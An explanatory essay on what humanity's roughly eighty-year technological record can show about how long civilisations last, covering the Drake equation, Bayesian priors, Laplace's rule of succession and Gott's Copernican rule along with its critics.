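# How long do technological civilisations last? What humanity's short record can and cannot tell us

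## What is being counted, and how long is the record?

A technological civilisation is a society with industry and science at or above the level of the mid-twentieth century. Astronomers want to know how long such societies last because the answer affects how many they might find among the stars. Other people want to know how long their own might last. The only evidence is humanity's history. Humanity first sent a rocket into space about eighty years ago, and its technological civilisation still exists. As of August 2026, there was no evidence that extraterrestrials exist, and Earth was the only place where anyone had found life (Taipei Times, 2026).

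A civilisation's longevity, which astronomers write as L, is the total time it lasts. Its age, A, is the time it has lasted so far. Age sets a lower limit on longevity, and it is hard to see what more we can learn from it. A civilisation could easily reach eighty years if civilisations typically lasted two centuries, and would be expected to if they typically lasted a million years.

### Eight clocks

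Even the age depends on which event starts the clock.

| Clock | Starting event | Age in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* | Oldest known fossils | about 300,000 years |
| Agriculture | First farming in the Near East | about 12,000 years |
| Industry | Start of Britain's industrial revolution, about 1760 | about 265 years |
| Radio | Marconi's first transmissions, 1895 | 131 years |
| Reaching space | German V-2 test rocket, June 1944 | 82 years |
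| Nuclear weapons | First test, in New Mexico, July 1945 | 81 years |
| Satellites | Sputnik 1, October 1957 | 69 years |
| Human spaceflight | Yuri Gagarin's orbit, April 1961 | 65 years |

The longest of these clocks has run some 4,600 times as long as the shortest, but none of them is wrong, because they time different things. The *Homo sapiens* clock measures how long people have lived with asteroids, eruptions and natural disease. The nuclear clock measures how long they have lived with weapons that might end their civilisation. The V-2 and the first nuclear bomb came thirteen months apart, so "about eighty years" serves for both. That figure also fits the definition of a technological civilisation, which excludes the steam engines of 1760.

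Writers on the subject disagree widely about when to start counting. Sagan (1963), in *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight*, counted from the building of large directional radio antennas, which made human technological civilisation only a few years old. Wright, Haqq-Misra and colleagues (2022), in *The Case for Technosignatures*, count the time for which a distant observer could have detected human technology, which they put at decades, or millennia if farming counts. The choice matters for forecasting because some rules multiply a civilisation's age by a fixed factor.

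Wright and colleagues point out that after some millions of years, geologists could still find the mark that industry left in the rocks but could no longer tell that technology had made it. An earlier technological species on Earth might therefore have escaped notice. Nobody has evidence of one, so humanity is the only known case, but it may not be the first.

### Five ways to end

The other end of the measurement is vaguer still, because people use "the end of civilisation" for at least five different events.

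Extinction is the death of every human. *Homo sapiens* survived without farming for about 288,000 years, or 96 per cent of its existence. In a tally of extinctions, those years count as survival, and so would a future of scattered foragers without electricity. A low rate of extinction is therefore compatible with technological civilisations that last a century or two.

Collapse is the loss of complex society, and it may or may not be permanent. Wright and colleagues allow that a catastrophe could destroy so much infrastructure, knowledge and material that large-scale technology never returns, and that a society starting again might find the easily reached resources already gone. They also argue that humans could redevelop what they have developed before, even from scratch. The Western Roman Empire fell, but its former provinces now have modern technology. A count of fallen empires therefore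 gives some idea of how often complex societies break down, but not of how often the breakdown is permanent.

Collapse with recovery needs a separate rate from extinction, because a civilisation can collapse repeatedly without dying out. In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) simulated ten imagined futures for Earth over a thousand years. In one of them, a low-impact society called "Living with the Land" starts with 600 units of resources, uses 2.5 a year and collapses when they run out after 240 years. It lies dormant for a century, recovers a tenth of its original stock, uses that up in 24 years and collapses again. As this cycle repeats, the society collapses seven times in the thousand years, or about once every 140 years, but never goes extinct. It is active for only 384 of those years. Blanco and colleagues call the active share the duty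 cycle, and it ranges from about 0.38 to 1 across their ten futures. They acknowledge that the numbers are assumptions that fit a set of stories about the future, so the simulation shows how far collapse and extinction rates can differ, but not how often real societies collapse.

A civilisation can also lose a single capability while everything else carries on. People walked on the Moon from July 1969 to December 1972, and nobody has done so since. The United States outlasted its Moon landings, so those three and a half years don't show how long an advanced society lasts. Spaceflight as a whole could also end, and a measure based on the ability to reach space would then stop counting even if the world was otherwise thriving.

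Finally, a civilisation that stops transmitting may still exist. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2017), in *The Drake Equation as a Function of Spectral Type and Time*, stress that L originally meant the time a civilisation spends communicating, which may be much shorter than the time it exists. It might adopt technology that leaks no signals, or give up spaceflight. Gertz (2021), in *The Drake Equation at 60*, records L both as the time spent transmitting and as a civilisation's life expectancy. Lecture notes from the University of Texas at Austin, *Average Lifetime of Technological Civilization*, suggest an L of perhaps decades for a society that stops its communication efforts but survives, and more than 100,000 years for one ended by most kinds of natural catastrophe. Using the first figure to forecast human survival would confuse the end of transmission with the end of the society. The opposite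 mistake is also possible, since Wright and colleagues note that solar collectors on an airless world might stay detectable for hundreds of millions of years after their builders had gone.

### Rates and evidence

The arguments about longevity draw on a small statistical vocabulary, and a box of light bulbs is enough to explain most of it.

Suppose a shop sells unlabelled bulbs from a bin of 200. A good factory made 50 of them and a poor factory made 150. Nine in ten of the good factory's bulbs last a year, but only three in ten of the poor factory's do. A customer buys one, leaves it on, and finds it still burning a year later. Which factory made it?

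The bin is the reference class, the group of cases with which the customer compares the bulb. A base rate is how often something happens in such a group, used as a first estimate for a new case: one bulb in four is good. That gives the customer's prior, the probability she holds before seeing any evidence, of 25 per cent. The likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if a given hypothesis were true. Here the evidence is a year of light, with a likelihood of 0.9 if the bulb is good and 0.3 if it is poor. If she bought the whole bin, 45 of the 50 good bulbs would still be burning after a year, and so would 45 of the 150 poor ones. Among the survivors the two kinds are equally common, so her posterior, the probability after she takes the evidence into account, is 50 per cent. The same sum in odds is quicker:

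posterior odds = prior odds × ratio of likelihoods = (1 : 3) × (0.9 : 0.3) = 1 : 1

This is a Bayesian update, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes. The answer depends as much on the mix of bulbs in the bin as on how long her bulb has lasted. If nine-tenths of the bulbs had come from the poor factory, the same year of use would have left her only 25 per cent sure that hers was a good one.

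Her bulb is still burning, so she knows its age but not its longevity. Statisticians call an unfinished case like this censored. A bulb's hazard rate is the chance that it fails in a given year if it has survived until then. For a poor bulb in its first year, the rate is 70 per cent. Blanco and colleagues use a hazard rate in the same way for shocks to a civilisation. For each simulated year, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the civilisation collapses if the number is below the hazard rate. At the highest rate in their ten futures, 0.005 a year, a shock arrives on average once in 200 years.

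A hazard rate can change with age. *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences* borrows three patterns from biology. Humans mostly survive until late middle age and then face a rising hazard. House sparrows face much the same hazard at every age, while clams die in great numbers when young and are fairly safe afterwards. What eighty years of survival can tell us about a civilisation's future depends heavily on which pattern it follows. *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (2021) offers an illustration, not a prediction, in which young civilisations die at a high rate and the danger falls much later, perhaps after a transition from organic to artificial life.

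We have no sample of civilisations whose lifetimes we can average. In *Sustainability and the Astrobiological Perspective*, Frank and Sullivan (2013) imagine rerunning Earth's history many times and averaging the lifetimes of the species that develop energy-intensive technology. They take 1,000 such species as a reasonable sample, since the random error in the average would then be about 3 per cent. This thought experiment gives "the typical lifetime of a technological civilisation" a meaning, but it doesn't provide any of the lifetimes needed to calculate it.

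### Where the question came from

The question took its modern form around 1960, among radio astronomers looking for other civilisations. In 1959 the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison proposed a search for interstellar radio signals. In a passage that Fermat's Library reproduces, they wrote that the lifetime of societies able to send such signals "is not known", and thought it unwarranted to deny that some might last for geological ages. The next year Frank Drake used a telescope at Green Bank, West Virginia, to listen for signals from two nearby stars, and heard none. In November 1961 he brought a small group to Green Bank and gave them a formula for the number of civilisations in the galaxy that might be detectable. Its last term, L, is the length of time such civilisations remain detectable.

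The astronomers Sebastian von Hoerner, Iosif Shklovskii and Carl Sagan soon concluded that the precision of the estimate depended mainly on L, because its value was uncertain over several orders of magnitude, as *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) recounts. Sagan wrote in 1963 that there was "not even one known terrestrial example" for L, so he described two extremes. Either a civilisation destroys itself within a hundred years of learning to communicate across space, which gives fewer than ten civilisations in the galaxy, or it learns to live with itself and lasts more than a hundred million years, which gives more than ten million. He settled on an average of ten million years because he thought it reasonable that a few per cent of civilisations would avoid destroying themselves. If we count from the arrival of large antennas, as he did, humanity has about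 a third left of the hundred years in which it might destroy itself.

These discussions took place under the threat of nuclear war. Charbonneau (2024), in *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection*, points out that the Cuban missile crisis came less than a year after Drake presented his equation, and that Morrison had worked on the atomic bomb and had seen what it did to Japan. Shklovskii warned in 1965 that any developing civilisation faces crises, and that one of them, such as the creation of artificial intelligent beings, might prove fatal. The following year he and Sagan asked in print whether technical civilisations tend to destroy themselves soon after they become capable of interstellar radio. According to Time's report on his paper in *Science*, von Hoerner already thought that an intelligent society might well flourish for only a few thousand years. Some societies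 would destroy themselves completely. Others would kill off only the higher forms of life, so that new civilisations could later evolve from whatever survived, and others would degenerate through soft living.

Von Hoerner later put a number on the danger of war. *Astronomical Aspects of Interstellar Communication* (1973) supposes that weapons systems become obsolete about every seven years and that each changeover carries a 10 per cent chance of war. The chance of unbroken peace after n changeovers is then 0.9ⁿ, which falls to one half after about 6.6 changeovers, or 46 years. The hazard rate is about 1.5 per cent a year. Those 46 years ended around 2018 without a nuclear war. His figures gave that outcome an even chance, so it is only weak evidence against them. The estimate is weak because he gave no evidence for the 10 per cent.

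The same paper contains a forecast that has fared worse. Von Hoerner fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population and found the match alarmingly good, with no sign of a slowdown up to 1970. The curve reached infinity in 2026. He meant this as a warning that something drastic had to change. The growth rate did fall, without the catastrophe he feared, and the world now has a little over eight billion people. Kaplan (1971), in *Extraterrestrial Civilizations*, a translation of a Soviet volume, had already dismissed such "explosions" as products of careless extrapolation. In Kaplan's view, a forecast holds for at most about as long as the record behind it, and usually for much less time, as with von Hoerner's, which failed within fifty years despite two thousand years of data.

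Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu attribute much of the early pessimism about L to the Cold War. Charbonneau goes further and argues that astronomers turned fear for their own world into a forecast for others. That origin does not make the fear unjustified, and the weapons still exist. But the early estimates varied widely, which suggests that little evidence constrained them. Von Hoerner's few thousand years, Drake's 10,000 and Sagan's ten million all rested on observations of one civilisation, which still existed. By 1973 von Hoerner was using 100,000 years, which he called "just a free guess". He was willing to infer from the Sun that most stars have planets, while admitting that one case gives no measure of the error. For longevity he lacked even one complete case, because our civilisation had not ended.

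## What can one unfinished case show about typical lifetimes?

Humanity's eighty years are evidence against very short typical lifetimes. If technological civilisations typically lasted twenty years, ours would be a rare exception. To work out how rare, we need a model of how civilisations end. The simplest assumes that the hazard rate never changes, as with the house sparrow. Lifetimes then follow an exponential distribution, which is determined by a single number, the mean lifetime τ (the Greek letter tau). The hazard rate is 1/τ.

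### How likely were eighty years?

The chance of getting through one year is 1 − 1/τ, and the chance of getting through A years in a row is that number multiplied by itself A times. If we cut the years into shorter and shorter steps, the product approaches

P(lifetime longer than A) = exp(−A/τ)

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. This is the likelihood of an unfinished case. A finished case that ended after exactly L years has a different likelihood, (1/τ) × exp(−L/τ), because the civilisation had to survive for L years and then end. Engineers use the same two formulas for machines. As Tian, Lewis-Beck and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying Prior Distributions in Reliability Applications*, explain, they multiply together one factor for each part that has failed and one for each part that is still running.

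With A = 80 years, the formula gives these values:

| Mean lifetime τ | Risk per year | Likelihood of lasting 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 5% | 0.02 |
| 80 years | 1.25% | 0.37 |
| 1,000 years | 0.1% | 0.92 |
| 1,000,000 years | 0.0001% | 1.00 |

The record is twenty times as likely if the mean lifetime is 80 years as if it is 20, but only 1.08 times as likely if the mean is a million years as if it is a thousand. Someone who first thought a million and a thousand equally probable would then favour a million by 52 to 48.

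The likelihood keeps rising towards 1 as the mean lifetime τ grows, so no particular mean fits the record best. Eighty years of survival can therefore set a lower limit on the mean but not an upper one. By a common convention, statisticians reject a hypothesis that gave the evidence less than a 5 per cent chance, which here rules out means below about 27 years, or hazard rates above 3.7 per cent a year. This still allows short lifetimes. A civilisation with a hazard rate of 1 per cent a year would reach eighty 45 per cent of the time, and one with von Hoerner's rate of 1.5 per cent would do so about 30 per cent of the time. These figures treat survival as ordinary evidence, which some philosophers dispute because nobody could have observed the alternative.

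### From a likelihood to a mean lifetime

A likelihood alone gives no probability for τ. The customer with the light bulb could work one out because she knew the mix of bulbs in the bin, but nobody knows the mix of civilisations. In *Contact Inequality*, Kipping, Frank and Scharf (2020) tried to estimate without that knowledge how old a civilisation would probably be if astronomers detected one. They began with what humanity's survival implies about τ.

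They assume that lifetimes follow an exponential curve, without claiming that this is true. The curve has only one unknown, and it describes the lifespans of fossil families reasonably well out to 400 million years. They accept that the hazard rate might fall as a civilisation proves itself durable, or rise as it gains the means to destroy itself. But allowing for either would add a second unknown, and one unfinished case is not enough to determine even the first.

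Next they need a prior for τ. They reject a narrow one, because the answer would simply repeat it and nobody would have learned anything. They reject a flat one too, because it can put too little weight on small values. They choose a Jeffreys prior, a recipe devised by the British scientist Harold Jeffreys so that an analyst gets consistent answers whether she works with, say, mean lifetimes or hazard rates. By their calculation it is proportional to τ^(−1/2), which makes a mean of 400 years half as probable, year for year, as a mean of 100. Multiplying prior and likelihood gives

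posterior ∝ τ^(−1/2) × exp(−A/τ)

The first factor falls as τ grows and the second rises. These effects balance at τ = 2A, so the posterior peaks at twice the present age, or 160 years.

It would be a mistake to read that peak as a forecast. Beyond 160 years the curve falls so slowly that the area under it grows without end, and the probabilities cannot add up to one unless someone imposes an upper limit on τ. If that limit is a million years, less than 2 per cent of the probability lies below a thousand years, peak included. Kipping and colleagues therefore also calculate the posterior mean, and find that it is about a third of the limit whenever the limit is far above the present age. Their formula gives these means for a civilisation eighty years old:

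| Upper limit on τ | Mean from the prior alone | Mean after 80 years of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 333 years | 479 years |
| 10,000 years | 3,333 years | 3,839 years |
| 1 million years | 333,000 years | 339,000 years |
| 10 billion years | 3.3 billion years | 3.3 billion years |

The middle column shows where the third comes from. A prior proportional to τ^(−1/2) has a mean of exactly a third of its upper limit, before humanity's record is considered. Eighty years of survival barely change that mean unless the limit is low, so the choice of limit largely determines the answer. Kipping and colleagues use ten billion years to illustrate the posterior. They later suggest a conservative limit of 9.43 times humanity's age, about 750 years, chosen so that humanity falls in the middle of the range of civilisations' ages. The mean is then about 380 years. They concede that such a limit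 makes civilisations that last a million years practically non-existent, and that this is a strong assumption.

The exponent is also open to question, because the textbook calculation for the mean of an exponential distribution gives a Jeffreys prior of 1/τ rather than τ^(−1/2). *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (Brewer, 2008) uses 1/τ for the average time that life takes to appear on a planet like Earth, because this prior spreads belief evenly over orders of magnitude and does not change if we switch from years to centuries. Using 1/τ in the calculation for civilisations moves the peak from 160 years to 80 and lowers the mean under a million-year limit from 339,000 years to 113,000.

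Brewer was correcting an earlier inference from a single planet. Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis had argued from life's early start on Earth that the chance of life arising on a planet like Earth was above 13 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. They gave equal prior weight to every possible chance of life arising in a 200-million-year step. Brewer showed that this is the same as a prior on the waiting time that falls as the inverse square of the wait, which nearly excludes very long waits. Under his own prior, the evidence favoured a short wait but could not rule out that life had begun only once in the universe. He could not state a range for the waiting time without an upper limit from another source.

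### Eighty safe years and Laplace's rule

The same choice of prior lies inside a much older and simpler method. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, given that it always has. His rule of succession states that if something has happened on all of n occasions, the chance that it happens on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eighty years without an end, the chance of another such year is 81/82, or 98.8 per cent. If that year passes safely, the chance for the year after is 82/83, and so on. For a whole century we multiply a hundred of these fractions, and nearly everything cancels:

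81/82 × 82/83 × … × 180/181 = 81/181 ≈ 45%

Zabell (1989) gives the general result that if the first m of n cases have gone one way, the chance that all n will is (m + 1)/(n + 1). Early twentieth-century philosophers found this disturbing, because it makes a general law improbable unless we have already observed most of the cases it covers. For civilisations, the formula always gives a low chance of surviving far beyond the length of the record. The chance of another million years is about one in 12,000, and the chance of lasting for ever is zero however long the record. In the 1930s J. B. S. Haldane and Jeffreys each proposed a rule that would allow for laws without exceptions.

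Laplace's rule starts from a uniform prior, which treats every yearly risk from 0 to 100 per cent as equally plausible. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight near the two extremes and changes the formula to (n + ½)/(n + 1), as Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* sets out. After 80 safe years, the chance of one more is 80.5/81, or 99.4 per cent, and the chance of another safe century is about 67 per cent.

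The 22-point gap comes entirely from the choice of prior, since both calculations use the same eighty years and the same likelihood, (1 − p)^80, where p is the yearly risk. Each prior can be treated as a few imaginary years added to the real ones. The uniform prior adds one year in which civilisation ended and one in which it did not, and the Jeffreys prior adds half a year of each kind. Because the real record contains no ends, the only ends counted are imaginary. The estimated risk for next year is therefore 1 in 82 with the uniform prior, and half an end in 81 years, or 1 in 162, with the Jeffreys prior. If the record contained forty real ends, the choice between adding one more and adding half of one would hardly matter.

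Neither prior looks much like what anyone believed in 1945. Someone who held the uniform prior that year would have given civilisation a 50 per cent chance of ending within twelve months and a 1 in 81 chance of surviving the next eighty years. Under the Jeffreys prior, the chance of surviving those eighty years was about 6 per cent. Brewer's complaint about uniform priors applies here too, because under the uniform prior an annual risk between 49 and 51 per cent is as plausible as one between 0 and 2 per cent.

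The estimate also depends on how the years are divided into trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists with the same ten years of data and no earthquakes. One treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of another quiet decade at 2/3. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 11/21. For civilisation, counting in blocks of twenty years gives a 50 per cent chance of another century, against 45 per cent in single years. Sevilla and Erdil recommend the value the answer approaches as the trials become very short, 1/(1 + t/T), where T is the time observed and t the time to come. With T = 80 and t = 100, that is 80/180, or 44 per cent. J. Richard Gott had reached the same formula by a different argument in 1993.

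We can compare all the priors so far directly by writing them as powers of τ. In the table, we use the same eighty years throughout, treat time as continuous, and cap τ at a million years, so a few figures differ by a point from those above.

| Prior on τ | What it treats evenly, or who uses it | Peak of the posterior | Mean of the posterior | Chance of another century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ^(−2) | every hazard rate (Laplace) | 40 years | 710 years | 44% |
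| τ^(−3/2) | Jeffreys prior for a yearly risk | 53 years | 10,000 years | 66% |
| τ^(−1) | every order of magnitude (Brewer) | 80 years | 113,000 years | 91% |
| τ^(−1/2) | Kipping and colleagues | 160 years | 339,000 years | 99% |

Each of these priors is an attempt to express ignorance, but the implied chance that civilisation ends within a century ranges from 1 to 56 per cent, depending on which prior is used.

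Searches for life on other planets run into the same difficulty. Kipping (2026), in *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround*, calculates how many planets must show no sign of life before an astronomer has strong evidence that the sign is absent everywhere. In the simplest case, the number is about ten with a uniform prior and 32 with a Jeffreys prior. When he also treats the rate at which lifeless chemistry imitates life as unknown, a survey needs at least 10,000 planets to be capable of giving strong evidence for life, and about ten trillion with some priors. Kipping still thinks diffuse priors are the most defensible choice, because a strong prior would decide the result before the survey begins. He instead proposes a better experiment that compares two groups of planets, but nobody can run such an experiment on civilisations.

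### What the number is good for

Governments need some estimate of the risk of catastrophe to decide how much to spend on preventing it, and they act on one even if nobody has written it down. The rule of succession at least produces an estimate by steps that anyone can check, and a critic who disagrees with the result can propose a different prior. According to the essay *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, people often use the rule when they have little evidence, or as a first guess before they consider more. It works well enough for that purpose, because it gives an event that has never happened a probability above zero and still lowers that probability to reflect eighty safe years.

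But Sevilla and Erdil warn that their formula does badly when we have good reason to expect a long wait and the observations cover only a short time, because the imaginary event then outweighs the real record. They consider estimates that build in outside knowledge better. The 45 per cent also depends on the starting date. If we count from British industrialisation in 1760, the same rule gives a 73 per cent chance of lasting another century. Inventions may also be a better thing to count than years. *A toy model for technological existential risk* applies Laplace's rule to inventions, using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's image of humanity drawing balls from an urn in which a black ball is a technology that kills everyone. The forecast for a century then depends on how many inventions people make in it.

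Estimates of lifetimes based on only a few failures can be very uncertain, even with far more data than we have on civilisations. Tian and colleagues describe a US Navy stock of about 20,000 missiles, of which 1,940 had been fired, with three rocket motor failures. The Navy wanted to know what share of the motors would fail within twenty years of manufacture. The confidence interval ran from 2.3 per cent to 99.99 per cent, which Tian and colleagues call "not useful". Engineers can often narrow such a range by using their experience of how similar parts wear out to set the prior. We have no such experience with civilisations, and our only example has not yet ended.

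### What another case would change

If astronomers found a second technological civilisation, also eighty years old and still going, the two likelihoods would multiply to exp(−160/τ), the same as if humanity had survived for 160 years. The floor on the mean lifetime would rise from 27 years to 53. Our chance of lasting another century would rise from about 45 to 62 per cent with the uniform prior, and from 67 to 78 per cent with the Jeffreys prior. A thousand-year mean would still give the evidence a likelihood of 0.85, so it would remain hard to tell from a million-year one. If the second civilisation had instead lasted a million years already, the floor would rise to about 330,000 years, provided that the two civilisations belonged to the same population and that astronomers allowed for long-lived ones being easier to find.

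A civilisation that had ended would supply the missing ceiling. Say that archaeologists on another planet dug up the remains of one that lasted 300 years. The combined likelihood is then

(1/τ) × exp(−380/τ)

The observed end adds a factor of 1/τ to the likelihood, which lowers it for long means. The likelihood now peaks at 380 years and is about 970 times lower at a million years. Under the prior that Kipping and colleagues chose, with a million-year limit, the median estimate of τ falls from about 258,000 years to 1,600. The four priors in the table now give humanity a 63, 70, 79 or 89 per cent chance of surviving another century, a narrower range than the earlier 44 to 99 per cent. One observed end would do more to reduce this disagreement than any number of additional civilisations known only to have survived eighty years.

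Brewer reaches a similar view about the origin of life. He thinks we could make a definite estimate if we either discovered life elsewhere or had a theory good enough to calculate the waiting time from first principles. For civilisations, such a theory would have to predict how often societies with nuclear weapons destroy themselves, and nobody has one.

If lifetimes are exponential, more cases would steadily improve the estimate. The random error in the average is about 100 per cent with one completed case, 32 per cent with ten, and 3 per cent with the thousand that Frank and Sullivan imagined. The average of a distribution with a longer tail would be much harder to estimate. In *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, Balbi and Grimaldi (2024) doubt that detectable technology has a typical duration, because the possible values may be spread so widely that their average describes none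 of them. One distribution they consider gives equal weight to each order of magnitude between one year and a billion years. Its mean is 48 million years, but half of all cases end within about 32,000 years, and only one in seven lasts as long as the mean. An astronomer who learned the complete history of one civilisation from this distribution and took it as typical would have an even chance of underestimating the mean by a factor of 1,500 or more. Wright and colleagues also suspect that a few extremely long-lived societies may dominate the average.

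## Does a civilisation's age predict how much longer it will last?

Every estimate so far has needed a prior over lifetimes, and the choice of prior has largely determined the answer. The American astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule that seems to need only an age. He thought of it in 1969, as a tourist at the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He later wrote in New Scientist that he had no reason to think he was visiting at a special point in the Wall's history, so he assumed a 50 per cent chance that he was in the middle half of it. At the start of the middle half, a quarter of the Wall's life would have passed, and it would last another three times its current age. At the end, three-quarters would have passed, and it would last another third of its current age. He told a friend that the Wall had a 50 per cent chance of lasting between two and two-thirds and 24 more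 years. It came down 20 years later, within that range.

### Gott's rule

Gott published the general version in Nature on 27 May 1993, as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*. The principle is named after the astronomer Nicolaus Copernicus, who argued that Earth is not at the centre of the universe. Gott assumes that an observer who arrives at no special time is equally likely to be at any point in the lifetime of whatever they are observing. The fraction of the lifetime that has already passed, r, is then equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1.

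The future is the remaining fraction, 1 − r, so the future divided by the past is (1 − r)/r. That ratio exceeds some number Y whenever r is smaller than 1/(1 + Y). Since all values of r are equally likely, the chance of this is 1/(1 + Y):

P(future > Y × past) = 1/(1 + Y)

Anything we observe therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again, and one chance in four of lasting more than three times as long again. For a 95 per cent range, Gott leaves out the first and last fortieths of the lifetime:

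past/39 < future < 39 × past

For a civilisation 80 years old, the chance of lasting another century is 1/(1 + 1.25), or 44 per cent. Sevilla and Erdil reached the same figure from Laplace's rule. *Past Longevity as Evidence for the Future* (2022) argues that this part of Gott's result is mathematically equivalent to Laplace's rule, but rejects Gott's derivation.

### Forecasts for the species and for spaceflight

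Gott took *Homo sapiens* to be 200,000 years old, which gives the species between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. The oldest fossils now suggest an age of 300,000 years, which changes the range to between 7,700 and 11.7 million. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott 2007) compares Gott's original forecast with one based on mammal species, which last two million years on average. The mammal data give between 50,000 and 7.4 million more years. The upper limits nearly agree, but Gott's lower limit is about a tenth of the mammal-based one, and the lower limit matters most to anyone worried about the next few thousand years.

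In 1993 people had been flying in space for 32 years, so the rule gave human spaceflight between ten months and 1,248 more years. Gott's forecast for the species was much longer, and he warned that humans could lose the means of leaving Earth and then die out as other mammals have. In an interview with the American broadcaster PBS, he recalled people in the 1960s saying that a Moon landing should wait until the 1990s, when it would be easier. By then it had become harder, because governments were willing to spend less.

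The programme was 45 years old when he wrote his 2007 paper, so his rule gave it an even chance of lasting another 45. He proposed using that time to plant a self-supporting colony on Mars. Sending eight settlers, with frozen eggs and sperm to widen the gene pool, would mean landing about 501 tons of people, supplies and vehicles. He calculated that NASA could land 2,146 tons on Mars if it launched as much mass as it had in the previous 45 years. His 45 years end in about 2051, and nobody has yet travelled to Mars.

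Human spaceflight is now 65 years old. The rule gives it a 95 per cent chance of lasting between 20 more months and 2,535 more years, and an even chance of lasting until 2091. The upper limit has doubled since 1993 only because people have kept flying in space.

The rule's predictions lengthen as spaceflight ages, but they remain consistent. In 1993 the rule gave spaceflight a 32/65, or 49 per cent, chance of reaching its present age of 65, and a 32/130, or 25 per cent, chance of reaching 130. Dividing the second by the first gives a 50 per cent chance of reaching 130 once it has reached 65. Applying the rule afresh at 65 gives the same answer. The philosophers Bradley Monton and Brian Kierland show in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (2006) that the two methods always agree.

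### Testing the rule on plays and presidents

Civilisations last too long for Gott to test his predictions on them, so he used plays and musicals instead. On the day his 1993 paper came out, he found 44 shows listed in the *New Yorker* as running on or off Broadway, rang each theatre to ask how long its show had been open, and waited for them to close. *Marisol* had been open for a week and ran for ten more days. *Cats* had been open for 3,885 days and ran for another 2,663. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) reports that 42 of the 44 had closed by 2016, all within the limits Gott had predicted.

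Gott also listed all 313 heads of state and government in power that day. When he reported the results, the rule had succeeded for 295 and failed for 17, with one still undecided. That is a success rate of 94.6 per cent, compared with the predicted 95 per cent. This count assumes that no leader then still in office would stay past the age of 100.

The ranges are very wide, with the top of each 1,521 times the bottom. When Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, the rule gave him between 3 and 4,953 more. Using the terms of earlier presidents, Gott narrowed this to between 72 and 4,295 days. Adding the constitutional limit of two terms and the historical odds of death, resignation and re-election, he got 226 to 2,796 days. Clinton served 2,795 more. All three forecasts were correct, and Gott accepts that the ones with more data are better. He recommends his own rule for cases where no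 such data exist, such as the lifetimes of intelligent species.

In *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2003) compares Gott's test to checking that a coin is fair by seeing whether a hundred tosses produce between 1 and 99 heads, a test most biased coins would also pass. Sober reports that a referee of his paper ran a finer test on the 38 shows that had closed by 2002. The referee divided each show's run into twenty equal parts and noted which part contained 27 May 1993. No part contained the date for more than four shows, and the date fell in the first half of the run for 20 shows and in the second half for 18. These results are close to what Gott's assumption implies.

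But the rule is almost guaranteed to do well on either test. If shows open at a steady rate, the ones running on an ordinary day are spread evenly across the stages of their runs, whatever makes shows close. The rule fails only for shows in the first or last fortieth of their runs, which is one show in twenty. Gott also calculated that his range would prove right for 96 per cent of the people alive in 1993, even though the same reasoning wrongly gives a man of sixty an even chance of reaching 120.

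Ord explains how a rule can be right often and still be a poor guide. Suppose we estimated everyone's remaining life once in each year of their lives, and each time guessed that they had as long left as they had already lived. Exactly half of our guesses would be too low and half too high, but we would give children far too little time and old people far too much. Ord calls such an estimate well calibrated but not accurate. Gott's tests establish that the rule is well calibrated, but a forecast for one civilisation of a given age also needs to be accurate.

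### Once we know the age

The physicist Carlton Caves based his main objection on this difference in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000). In one example, a prisoner wakes in a room where a timer will release poison gas thirty minutes after someone sets it. If she cannot read the timer, she is as likely to be in the first fifteen minutes as in the last fifteen, and Gott's reasoning is sound. If she can see that twenty minutes have passed, she has ten minutes to live, but Gott's rule would give her a two-thirds chance of living longer than that.

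The objection also holds when lifetimes vary. In a hypothetical galaxy, four civilisations begin every year, of which three last exactly 100 years and one lasts exactly 1,000. A traveller who visits one at random, without knowing its age, has an even chance of finding it in the first half of its life, as Gott's rule requires. If she then learns that it is 80 years old, its chance of lasting more than another 20 years is 25 per cent, because three of the four civilisations that began 80 years ago will end by then. Gott's rule gives 80 per cent. If it were 150 years old, it would be certain to last another 850 years, but the rule gives that only a 15 per cent chance. The rule overestimates survival at some ages and underestimates it at others, and these errors cancel across the whole galaxy.

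Caves returned to the argument in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), where he pictures such a population as dots on a graph, with each civilisation's past on the horizontal axis and its future on the vertical. Civilisations with the same total lifetime lie evenly along a diagonal line, and Gott's probability is the share of each diagonal that lies above a certain slope. That share is the same for every diagonal. Finding out the age, however, confines us to a single vertical line, and the spread of dots along it depends only on how common each lifetime is. If S(t) is the share of civilisations that last longer than t, then

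P(future > Y × past, given the past) = S((1 + Y) × past)/S(past)

Gott's rule gives a civilisation of any age t a probability of 1/(1 + Y) of lasting at least another Yt years. This holds at every age only if S(t), the probability of lasting longer than t, falls as 1/t. The rule therefore assumes a specific prior, in which the probability density of a total lifetime T falls as 1/T². Under this prior, of all the civilisations that last at least ten years, half last at least twenty, a tenth last at least a hundred and a hundredth last at least a thousand.

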